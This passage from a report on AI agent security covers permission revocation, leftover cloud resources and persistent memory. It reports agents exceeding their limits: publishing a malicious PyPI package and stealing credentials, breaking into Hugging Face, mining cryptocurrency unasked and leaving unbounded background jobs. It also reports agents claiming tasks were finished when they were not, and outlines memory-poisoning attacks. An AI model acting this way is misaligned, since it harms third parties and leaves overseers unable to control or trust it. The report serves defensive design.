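Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called PORTICO to close this gap. It sits between the model and its tools, and in the timeout task it works as follows:

1. Before the task, somebody writes a contract. It lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each extra right, and what it may never do.
2. The agent requests the serialization file. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for this task, this file and this kind of operation.
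3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the tools it offers the model.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO rejects the call before anything happens. The file's name may still be in the model's context, but the name alone gives no access.

The model can't extend a right by writing that it still needs the file. PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as the result of a test PORTICO launched or a decision from an authenticated person. Under this design, Monday's handle would be useless in Thursday's run because it belongs to another task, and there would be no reason to list the serialization file in a contract for documentation work.

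The main experiment compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs within scope. Afterwards, the agent could reread the file in all ten attempts with the non-revoking version and in none with PORTICO. In a separate check of six attempted writes, the non-revoking version executed all of them and PORTICO executed none. These differences are largely expected, because the comparison version had revocation switched off. The more informative result is that withdrawing the right did not stop any of the ten runs from succeeding.

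In larger tests, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs on a set of coding tasks, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools and files. In supplementary runs on real Python projects, it completed 31 of 42, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some runs failed because the contract ended a right too early or provided no trusted way to restore it, and others failed because the model didn't request a new grant.

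Most of these tasks were small, controlled test setups, and the attempts at reuse happened within the same task. The experiments therefore support the mechanism but don't measure how often a later run inherits a right. Santos-Grueiro also didn't measure the effort of writing contracts, which could decide whether anyone adopts the system.

### Checking authority at the moment of effect

Revoking a permission at the end of a task doesn't help if an approval changes while an action is in progress. An agent may read an approval, prepare a change and send it, and the user may then withdraw the approval before the service applies the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent.

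Commit-time authorization requires a live approval for the exact change, and the facts that approval depended on must still be true. One approval must meet both conditions. Suppose a user approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and a second approval covers that version until the user withdraws it. The first approval is still live and version 8 is current, so a service that checked those two facts separately would accept the change. But no live approval covers version 8, so the check rejects it.

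Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws that had already been fixed in three deployed agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12, the product executed something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change, such as somebody rewriting a script after a user had approved it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection gives no failure rate for agents in general.

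Another experiment tested whether models notice such changes. It used 18 synthetic tasks in which the prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval for it and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table counts the runs, out of 36, in which the model completed the task with an unauthorized change on an unprotected service.

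| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Claude Fable 5 showed a similar pattern in the runs its provider didn't refuse. A notice helped every model. A status tool helped mainly when the model used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 runs while Sonnet did so in only 12. Operators therefore can't count on an agent to check whether its permission is still valid. When the service itself checked, it blocked every unauthorized change, but that result was guaranteed because the experiment scored the runs by the same rule.

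The test closest to ordinary work used OpenHands, a system for running coding agents, on two historical software bugs. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, the release service silently withdrew permission to publish to production. A service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 fixes anyway. The protected version published none of them, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent then published to a staging area, a fallback that the instructions had named and for which it had separate approval. In separate timing tests, the monitor added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. These results all come from prototypes with policies written for the experiments.

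Commit-time authorization would not by itself have stopped Thursday's edit. It treats an "always allow" decision as a live grant if the approval service can derive permission for the exact change from the scope it recorded. Nobody had withdrawn Monday's rule, and its scope included the file. The check would have failed only if the operator had added a condition, such as the repair still being open. The method catches permissions that somebody has withdrawn or whose stated conditions have changed, but it can't detect when a permission has outlasted a purpose that nobody recorded.

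### Why delegation complicates revocation

An agent can pass its rights to sub-agents, queued jobs and scheduled work, all of which can act after the agent has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a run working under grant A queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the run's token and sees its process exit. These three signals are accurate, but they don't cover the queue, and a remote worker then picks up the job and completes the reservation.

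An obvious solution is to revoke a grant together with every grant derived from it, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does with tokens. *AgentKernel* (2026) applies the same rule to sub-agents and also limits how long their rights last to the time their parent has left. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, likewise rejects any delegation that widens rights or extends their expiry. It limits chains to three delegations by default and gives short-lived sub-agents tokens that last minutes.

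Revoking a whole branch of a tree of agents works when every agent has one parent. In Zhu and Wang's example, the remote worker also serves grant B, which is still valid. Revoking the branch would stop the work for B too, but leaving the worker active could let it use B's authority to finish the work for grant A. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking a single link between two agents. An agent stays active if it still has a valid path to an authorized source and otherwise loses its access.

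To do this, the system has to record where each permission came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a case in which an agent has scheduled a data export. In the first, the agent's only permission comes through a manager agent. In the second, the organization has also granted it permission directly. A list of current permissions would show that the agent can export in both versions, but if the organization later revokes the manager's grant, the export should stop in the first and proceed in the second.

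Choi and colleagues prove that for N agents below the organization, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different histories can give the same picture of who can reach whom and still require different decisions later. With ten agents, the picture omits at least 45 yes-or-no facts. A database can easily keep these facts, but a model relying on a summary can't do so as easily. When they gave four open-weight models pairs of such cases with a short extract of the events, the models got both answers right in at most two of 16 pairs. When the models also received a trusted decision for each case, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The cases came from a generated benchmark and the extract left out relevant history, so the test mainly supports having an authorization service make the decision.

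Zhu and Wang's protocol first records the revocation of grant A, after which nobody can issue new rights under it. Each provider then puts up a barrier at the point where it would make a change permanent, and accounts for every job that depended on A, including jobs in transit to another provider. The shared worker can continue only if the system explicitly moves its work to grant B. The protocol reports that A's authority has ended, that it hasn't, or that the evidence is insufficient, and it never counts a timeout as success.

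The protocol matched the expected outcome in all 17 test cases. Cancellation alone let a late job through in both runs that tried it, and so did recording the revocation without barriers. With both measures in place, the system rejected the job. The test suite used no real providers, so it tested the protocol's logic but not its deployment. If a real service offers no way to query, block or confirm its pending work, the protocol can't certify that the authority has ended.

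### Authority that expires when the parent stops

Barriers require the operator to reach every provider. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) instead makes a sub-agent's authority lapse unless its parent agent keeps renewing it. The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. The sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat in every request, and the service checks the heartbeat's age against a local clock. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and its sub-agents lose access without receiving any message.

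The longest time W for which a sub-agent can continue is

W ≤ A + h + ε

where A is the maximum age of a heartbeat that the service accepts, h is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. At the recommended settings, A is 30 seconds and h is 10, so the bound is 40 seconds with synchronized clocks and 41 if they differ by a second. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. In one stress test with three levels of agents, access ended after 8.16 seconds against a stated bound of 8, a small overshoot that the paper counts as a pass.

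Deochake also ran five GPT-4o-mini workers in a sandbox and stopped their parent. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The paper reports a 90-fold improvement, which compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

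The workers made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds, or about four a second. At that rate they could make about 160 calls in a full 40-second window, and faster workers could make more. Ding and colleagues mention an alternative that limits the number of operations after revocation instead of the time, so the bound doesn't depend on the agent's speed.

The guarantee requires reasonably accurate clocks and a signing key that nobody can steal from the parent. It also takes effect only when the parent stops, so if the parent runs continuously, its sub-agents keep their authority after their tasks are done. Deochake suggests giving the underlying tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat controls their use. But if the operator restarts the parent within that time using the same signing key, a leftover sub-agent that receives the new heartbeats could regain its access. Using a new key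 for every run would prevent this.

### The problem of too many questions

These schemes can all lead to more refusals, and an operator might reasonably worry that rules intended to shorten permissions could produce more permanent ones. Users who have to approve the same thing ten times a day may stop reading the question and choose the broadest option available, as Monday's user did after one question.

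Some of the experiments support this worry. In one set of tests, the commit-time study tied each approval to the whole version of a ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. This caused three or four needless refusals for each model. Eleven of PORTICO's 42 runs were incomplete, and failures like these might also persuade a team to turn revocation off. But the approvals in these studies were scripted or came from a written policy, so the studies don't show how often real users would give in.

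A permission can be withdrawn without asking the user. PORTICO ends a right automatically when the tests pass, and it can grant the next one from the contract, also without asking. This shifts the work to whoever writes the contract, but they do it once per kind of task, not in the middle of one. Tying an approval only to the facts that matter for it can also reduce needless refusals. In one comparison by Santos-Grueiro, this approach allowed all nine harmless changes, while a cruder check on the state of the whole service refused them.

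Other systems are designed to ask for approval less often. Zhou and Zhang describe Prudentia, which helps an agent choose plans that need fewer approvals, and Janus, which applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. A third approach lets people save decisions to allow, ask or deny, based on an action's consequences. A saved "allow" is a standing permission, so this approach works only if the rule is narrow. Permanent permission to run the tests is probably harmless, unlike permission to publish to production.

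Much of the trouble comes from letting users grant permission only "once" or "always". Monday's user wanted to avoid answering for every edit, and an "allow until this task ends" option would have required only one answer. With that option, if three tasks a month need the serialization file, the user answers three questions a month, and the documentation run has to ask before it touches the code.

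## Files, background processes and cloud resources left in place

When an agent's permissions end with its task, it can't make further changes, but what it has already made remains. Files stay on disk, servers keep running, and anyone can still download a package the agent published to a public registry. The operator has to deal with these separately, even after cancelling every key and permission the agent had.

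### What keeps a leftover in place

| Kind of leftover | What keeps it there | Who pays | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive data: files, caches, disk snapshots | The disk or storage account that holds it | The owner of the storage | Deleting every copy, or a storage rule that deletes old data |
| Active leftovers: background processes, scheduled jobs, servers | A running machine, or a scheduler that starts the work again | The owner of the machine or cloud account | Stopping the work and removing whatever restarts it |
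| Published objects: packages, public repositories | The host, and everyone who has made a copy | The host, and each holder of a copy | The host can stop new downloads, but only the holders can delete their copies |

Passive data costs little to store, so it is easy to forget. For example, cloud providers usually keep snapshots, which are copies of a disk at one moment, when a customer deletes the disk, because a backup should survive the loss of the original. If an agent saves a key to a file on Monday and deletes the file on Tuesday, a snapshot taken in between still contains the key. Some passive data also takes effect later, such as a changed container image, which does nothing until the harness starts the next container from it.

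A scheduled job is idle most of the time, so it may not show up in a list of running processes. It can also create more resources that are left running. Suppose a server costs $0.10 an hour, or $2.40 a day. If a run leaves one server behind, it costs $72 over 30 days. If the run leaves a job that starts a new server every night and never stops one, there are 30 servers after 30 nights and the total bill is $1,116. If someone deletes the servers but misses the job, it will start another one the next night.

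### A server started from inside a container

Suppose the nightly-report agent is working in a container on the company's own machine and finds that the sales data is too large to process there. It uses the company's cloud key to start a server with its own disk and copies the data there. It then creates a job in the cloud provider's scheduler to repeat the calculation at 2 a.m. every night. Inside the container, it starts a background process to watch the progress. The agent delivers the report, and the harness deletes the container.

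| What the agent made | After the container is gone | Where the operator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files and the progress watcher | Gone | The harness's transcript, if the harness keeps it outside the container |
| Cloud server | Still running, at $2.40 a day | The provider's list of servers, and the bill |
| The server's disk, with the sales data | Still there, and it may stay after somebody deletes the server | The provider's list of disks |
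| Nightly job | Starts again at 2 a.m. | The provider's list of scheduled jobs |

The container was only where the agent sent its requests from. Revoking the cloud key wouldn't stop the server, because the provider has already started it. The nightly job would probably continue too, since cloud schedulers commonly run jobs under a separate identity.

Where the agent creates a schedule affects whether it persists and how easily it can be found. If the agent had used cron, the standard Unix scheduler, inside the container, the schedule would have disappeared with everything else there. If it had used cron on the new server, the job would have survived but would not appear in the provider's list of scheduled jobs, so somebody would have to log in to the server to find it.

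Each record is incomplete. The provider's audit log shows which identity created the server and when, but if all 200 runs a day share the identity report-agent, it doesn't show which run created it. The bill lists the server's cost but not its purpose, and it omits anything that is free. The transcript shows the purpose, but somebody has to find the right passage.

A search of transcripts can miss incidents, as Anthropic found in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July the company searched 141,006 test runs for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real systems, and found three. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that this search had missed a set of transcripts, and that in August it had found a fourth incident, from January. It then broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts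 and found no other case as serious. An operator who relies on transcripts alone to find abandoned servers could face similar delays while the servers keep running.

### Resources and debris

The server is a resource for Tuesday's run if that run can find it and log in, because the run then gains a copy of the sales data and computing power that nobody granted it for Tuesday's work. If the run's key only lets it read the sales database, the run can't use the server. The server is then debris, but it still costs $2.40 a day, and the data on it could still leak.

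An outsider may also be able to use something that no later run can reach. Sorting leftovers by cost can put those that give a later run the most access near the bottom of the list. A forgotten snapshot that costs a few cents a month may contain an administrator's password, but it would rank below an idle server that has no stored credentials and may be useful only for computing.

This test only partly applies to scheduled jobs, because they keep running even if no later run finds them. A job that copies a file every night does so whether or not any agent has a record of it. If the job starts an agent, it creates the later run itself and can supply that run's instructions and credentials.

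### Background jobs that outlasted their tasks

The clearest documented cases come from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness with persistent memory and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock with a 20-gigabyte persistent disk.

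In one test, a researcher tried four times to get agents stuck in loops. The researcher first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped properly after about three minutes. The researcher then asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and watch that file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash replied that the processes would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

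The third attempt, a conversation between Ash and another agent called Flux, ended on its own after about six minutes. In the fourth, the researcher told the two agents to keep replying to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Flux also created a cron job that would check for new messages indefinitely.

Two of the four attempts therefore left something running after a short request. The two scripts were mostly debris, since a file of timestamps has little use. Flux's job is closer to a resource because it gives the agent a reason to act without a new request. Both cases used few resources. The conversation used sixty thousand tokens over nine days, fewer than 7,000 a day, but nobody had set a date for it to end.

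The study also shows how stored data can build up. A researcher asked two agents she didn't own to keep a file of all their conversations with her, and the file grew with every exchange. She also sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, and the email server then stopped working. The storage burden fell on the owner, and the agents had not told him the data was building up.

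These are individual cases, so they can't be used to estimate failure rates. The researchers were trying to cause trouble, and the agents had unrestricted command-line access on machines that were never wiped. Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents rarely set up schedules for themselves without explicit instructions. Scheduled tasks in the study often failed to start because of software bugs, so more reliable schedulers would leave more working jobs behind.

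Another well-known case is weaker evidence of persistence than it may appear. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent model called ROME, describes an agent that, unasked, opened a remote-access connection from a cloud machine to an outside address and used the training graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. When the developers compared the firewall alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, as one would expect if it gained the resources afresh each time. The alerts recurred across several runs, which could suggest that something had stayed in place between them, but the report describes no traffic continuing between episodes that would be evidence of a leftover process.

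### Ledgers, expiry dates and automatic deletion

An operator can't rely on the agent to list what it has left behind. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues' agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted them. A better source is a resource ledger, which is a list of everything a run creates and how to remove it. A program outside the sandbox keeps the ledger and makes the requests to the cloud provider on the agent's behalf:

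1. When the agent asks for a server, the program first writes an entry with the run's number, the type of resource, an expiry date and the steps for removing it.
2. It creates the server with the run's number attached as a tag, a label that the provider shows in its lists. It adds the provider's identifier for the server to the entry.
3. When the run ends, the program works through the entries from newest to oldest. In the nightly-report case it deletes the scheduled job first and the server second, so the job can't start anything in between.
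4. It asks the provider whether each item is gone, including disks that may outlast their servers, and keeps the entry open until the provider confirms it.
5. Every hour, a separate cleanup program compares the ledger with the provider's lists and deletes anything past its expiry date.

The program writes the entry before it creates the server, so a crash can't leave a server without an entry. After a crash, the cleanup program can search for the tag and find any server that was created.

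The comparison in the last step also reveals resources that were not recorded in the ledger. A server with no matching entry came from a person, another system or an agent with its own cloud key. Some providers can refuse requests to create untagged resources, which prevents some unrecorded resources from being created. A tag can also name the person or team responsible, so the operator knows whom to ask before deleting a resource.

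Expiry dates limit how many leftovers exist at once. Suppose there are 200 runs a day and one in 50 leaves a server behind, adding four servers a day. If somebody deletes each server 30 days after it starts, 120 leftover servers are running at any time and cost $288 a day. With a one-day expiry date, four are running and cost $9.60 a day. An expiry date written in a tag works only if a program reads it and deletes the server.

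Automatic deletion will sometimes remove something that people still need. A team can limit the damage by stopping an expired server and deleting it a week later, which gives the owner time to object. Stopping the server ends the computing charge and prevents it from acting, but the disk still costs money and the data remains during that week. A team can also let a run extend the expiry date while it is working, provided the extensions stop when the run does.

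Spending limits are less precise. A limit of $500 a month would catch an agent that started a hundred servers, but six idle servers cost only $432 a month and could run forever without reaching it if the account had few other charges. Many cloud budgets only send a warning, and billing data can arrive hours late. A limit protects against a very large bill but is a poor way to find a single forgotten server that a later run could use.

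### Packages and repositories that others copy

The ledger works for resources the operator controls. Once an agent publishes something, other people can copy it, and deleting the original does not delete their copies.

In one of Anthropic's three July incidents, its Mythos 5 model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while taking a security test built by Irregular. Anthropic had incorrectly told the model that it had no internet access. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner. The package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

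In a later assessment, Anthropic adds that the model published three versions of the package. The company now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. If that is right, the package probably reached no ordinary developers.

The package may not have outlasted the run, because the model was preparing another package when its session timed out. The stolen credentials matter more, because removing the package from PyPI did not revoke them, and the security company could do so only if it knew of the theft. Anthropic discovered the incident on July 24 and notified the three affected organizations on July 27. By July 30 it had been able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

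OpenAI's agents left a larger collection when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), an agent placed the output of its commands in datasets in public repositories and read it back from a sandbox elsewhere. The security company HiddenLayer found two of the repositories, catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 (94%). Another HiddenLayer page gives the total as 547. The catalog covers the repositories' histories as well as their current files, so it can include versions that later uploads replaced.

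The uploads took place over less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so the catalog is only a partial record. HiddenLayer's longer account, republished by SC Media, describes tools, command output, stolen files and working credentials. One of the credentials gave temporary access to Amazon's cloud. The agent posted it two or three hours after it was issued, which left anyone who found it immediately three or four hours to use it before it expired at 00:13 the next morning. A database credential in the same collection had no expiry date. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party, which could then replace them.

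The recovered files also show that a later run took records left by an earlier one. The agent had copied five files out of Hugging Face's systems, all from an earlier security test by an AI agent: that agent's strategy notes, session transcript, summary and error log, and the feedback from the program that checked its work. The files contained information but did not provide access, and the copying alone doesn't establish that they helped the later run.

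Hugging Face had sent all the repository files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers can still get them. HiddenLayer also has its own copies of 510 files. Deleting the two repositories would not remove any of these copies, and nobody can rule out others.

### What an operator can do after publication

Revoking a credential disables every copy of it, but there is no equivalent way to disable copies of a customer's address or a company's network plan, because their value is in the information itself. A software package can be partly disabled. The registry can stop new downloads, and antivirus programs can block known copies, but these measures don't undo the effects of code that has already run.

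Ding and colleagues list deletion propagation among the rules that persistent agents should follow, meaning that deleting a record should also delete anything derived from it. An operator can enforce this in its own caches and backups, but it has to ask anyone else who holds derived data to delete it.

When an action can't be undone, the operator can still take a compensating action, which makes up for the earlier one without erasing it. For example, a refund compensates for a mistaken payment, although both transactions stay on record. For a malicious package, the operator can report it to the registry, publish a warning that explains how to recognize the copies, and contact the owners of systems that installed it. For disclosed personal data, the operator can notify the people affected.

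The ledger can help here too, if each entry records the compensating action and the information needed to carry it out. For a published package, the entry would include the registry account, the exact versions, the time of publication and any addresses that contacted the collection point. This information is easiest to collect during the run, and some of it may exist only in the container. People can also keep making copies while compensation is under way. At the rate of the PyPI case, if the registry had taken a day to remove the package instead of an hour, there would have been 360 systems to contact instead of 15. Requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes anything slows the agent, but it is the only one of these measures that works before the first copy exists.

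## Persistent memory stores

An agent can use a server left over from an earlier run only if it can find the server, for example by reading a note saved during that run. Persistent memory is text or data that an agent system stores in one run and supplies to the model in later ones. Many agents write such notes without being asked. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, 96% of which the system had created on its own.

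### How a note reaches a later run

A note passes through four stages:

1. **Writing.** Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe two arrangements. In ChatGPT, the model calls a memory tool during the conversation. In systems such as Mem0, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to save. A manager may finish after the agent's last reply, so an operator who checks the moment a chat ends can miss a note.
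2. **Storage.** Some agents keep notes in plain text files and others in a database. An agent may also save a skill, which is a description of how to do a job, sometimes with a program attached.
3. **Selection.** A system can load every note, let a second model choose, or run a similarity search. For the search, it converts each note and the new request into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and picks the notes closest to the request.
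4. **Loading.** The harness puts the chosen notes into the model's context.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe how agents like OpenClaw load stored notes. When a message or a scheduled job activates the agent, the harness builds a system prompt from these notes, the agent's instructions, its tool and skill descriptions, and the session's history. The model reads this prompt before the user's request. In all four agents they tested, trusted and untrusted text shared one context, so no technical barrier stops a model from treating a note as an instruction.

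Memory is separate from the model's weights, which don't change when an agent saves a note, and from the conversation history, which the harness can clear without deleting the notes. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) uses this separation to test whether agents keep a stable identity. Each of its 32 test items starts a new conversation, but all 32 share the same stored files, so an identity change made in one conversation can affect the next only through those files.

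### A note as a resource and as a pointer

A note can itself be a resource, for example when it contains a working key. Agents like OpenClaw need keys and account logins to act for their users, as Pirch and colleagues point out, so these agents have secrets they could write down. A note can also be a pointer, which records where a resource is but doesn't give access to it.

Suppose Monday's run of the nightly-report agent leaves the cloud server that holds the sales data running, as in the earlier case, and also saves a note with the server's address. The harness then deletes the container and clears the conversation. It gives every run the same login key, which the server accepts, and the network allows the connection. The agent has permission to create servers but not to list them. Tuesday's run therefore meets three of the four conditions for carry-over without the note, but it needs the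 note to meet the fourth, which is being able to find the server.

| Change before Tuesday's run | Can the run use the server? | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The server, the data and the note |
| Somebody deletes the note | No, it can't find the server | A server that costs $2.40 a day and still holds the data |
| Somebody changes the login key | No, the server rejects the new key | The server, the data and a note that leads to them |
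| Somebody deletes the server and its disk | No, the server is gone | A note with an outdated address |

Deleting the note is the weakest of these remedies, because any run that finds the address another way can still use the server. Deleting the server is the most reliable, but the outdated note should also be deleted. If the cloud provider gives the address to another customer, a later run could follow the note and try to send sales data to that customer's machine.

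### What survives when the conversation is cleared

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested whether notes affect an agent after a reset. They measured persistent sycophancy, in which an agent writes down a claim it accepted from a user and relies on it in a later chat. In one task, the user insists that discarding belongings is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". When asked in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, with no mention of the method, the agent still tells the client to catalog every item under that name.

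Each task has two stages, with a reset between them:

1. The test program restores a clean sandbox and runs a five-turn chat that contains the claim.
2. It waits 15 or 20 seconds for background writing to finish, then records what the agent saved.
3. It clears the conversation, the agent's planning notes, temporary tool results and the runtime cache. It keeps the user profile, the memory files and any saved skills.
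4. It opens a new chat with three questions. Anything from the first chat can reach this one only through the saved files.
5. It discards or restores the sandbox, so nothing passes to the next task.

Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks with each of 16 models on two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. The models ranged from GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The table shows the downstream failure rate, which is how often later answers relied on the claim, averaged over four ways of relying on it.

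| Runs compared | Agent saved the claim | Agent did not save it |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 68.1% | 35.6% |
| Later questions from a different domain | 43.4% | 17.8% |
| Newest models in four families | 40.8% | 16.8% |
| Their predecessors | 75.9% | 47.3% |

A model can side with a claim it has no note of, so the effect of the note is at most the difference between runs with and without one, which is 32.5 percentage points across all runs. Part of that difference may arise because the agents chose what to save, and an agent that readily accepts a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it later. The difference shrinks to 28.4 points among runs of the same task and to 25.3 among runs with the same model and framework. But it was positive in all 32 combinations, so it is hard to attribute entirely to agreeable models.

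The experiment is good evidence that a conversation still influences later ones after it is cleared. It provides little evidence about acquired access, because the tasks involved opinions and advice, and no later chat gained a key, an account or a server. The 68.1% figure doesn't measure the chance that a leftover key will work. Each task also had only one later chat, immediately after the first, so the results don't show how long a note's effect lasts.

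OpenClaw saved 77% of claims presented as a procedure for future tasks but only 7% of those presented as personal opinions. Hermes-Agent saved 57% and 23%, respectively. A note on where to run large calculations is more like a procedure than an opinion, so agents might save such notes often, but nobody tested this.

### Stored notes that become permission

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent's saved note is later used to justify an action. It describes a problem called authority collapse, in which the note keeps a claim but loses the information about its source that limited its use. For example, a user may say that they live in Seattle, or an outside report may say so. If both are saved as "The user lives in Seattle", the agent can't tell in a later run whether the claim came from the user, and only the user's own statement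 justifies changing the address on the account. In 38.8% of the study's runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing remark into a settled preference.

Zhan and colleagues' benchmark has 350 pairs of customer-service histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it in one, while in the other it comes from a source that can't authorize the later action, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. They combined seven ways of writing memory with seven models. Authority collapse, in which an unauthorized claim is saved with too much authority, occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination discarded every unauthorized claim. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of unauthorized claims, saved 17.8% with too much authority and saved 8.2% correctly, so about two in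 three of the saved claims had the wrong authority.

Next, they gave the seven models a prepared note and a task that depended on it.

| What the model received | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Note without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note that mentions its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note without its source, and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
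| Note with the strictest label that any source in the conversation would get | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Note without its source, but with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note that mentions its source, with a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models acted about equally often whether or not they had authority. The warning and the strictest label made the models act less often, but no more selectively. Only the correct labels led them to act more often with authority than without it.

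In a complete system, where another model assigned the labels, unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 (16.9%) to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140. Zhan and colleagues had used some of those histories to choose the models for the system. On the 70 pairs they had held back, unauthorized actions fell from ten to none, though zero cases in 70 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The labeling rule was also simple, since it treated every tool result as unauthorized, while a real company would trust some tools.

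A note can't change a service's access rules. If report-agent has read-only access to the sales database, a note saying it can write there doesn't give it write access. Authority collapse matters when the agent is already able to take an action and only its own judgment could stop it. For example, nobody approved using the server in Monday's note for later reports, but the note contains only an address, so Tuesday's run may treat using that server as the normal procedure.

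### Planted memories

An outsider can exploit the same weakness by getting false information into an agent's memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested documents containing hidden text meant to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. The outsider had no access to the memory store and took no part in the later session. The table covers the 200 planted memories meant to influence an agent's actions. Its last two columns apply to later requests on a related topic.

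| Model | Saved by the model itself | Saved by a separate manager | Selected in a later session | Acted on once selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

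The models differed most at the writing stage. Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a planted memory, but it acted on memories already in the store in 60% of cases. With a separate memory manager, the whole sequence succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated some of the attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. On each site, 24 of 25 attacks led to a saved memory. Because they had picked attacks that had already worked, the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't give a success rate.

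Instructions not to save anything from outside documents helped some models much more than others. With the best-performing instruction, Kimi K2.6's rate of saving memories meant to change the assistant's behavior fell to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that instruction raised the rate to 64.6%.

For requests on unrelated topics, the memory manager still selected a planted memory in 13% to 18% of cases. Suppose 20 of an operator's 200 daily runs concern a note's topic. If the memory manager selects the note in 95% of those runs and 15% of the other 180, the note reaches 19 related runs and 27 unrelated ones. The rates may differ for notes about servers, but an operator can't assume that only relevant runs will receive them. If the system loads all its notes every time, each note reaches all 200 runs.

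### Why deletion can fail

Deleting a note removes one record, but the system may have copied its content elsewhere. Ding and colleagues list raw logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and saved skills as places where it can remain. In the nightly-report case, after someone deletes Monday's note, a weekly summary might still mention the server, and a skill for large calculations might still contain the server's address.

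To delete a note completely, the system needs a record of everything it derived from that note. One design that Ding and colleagues describe withdraws all the derived records when somebody deletes the source, then restores only those it can rebuild without that source. This fails if the system has merged many notes into one summary without recording which sentence came from which note. Permanent histories, which some designs keep for auditing, preserve these links but don't allow anyone to erase the content.

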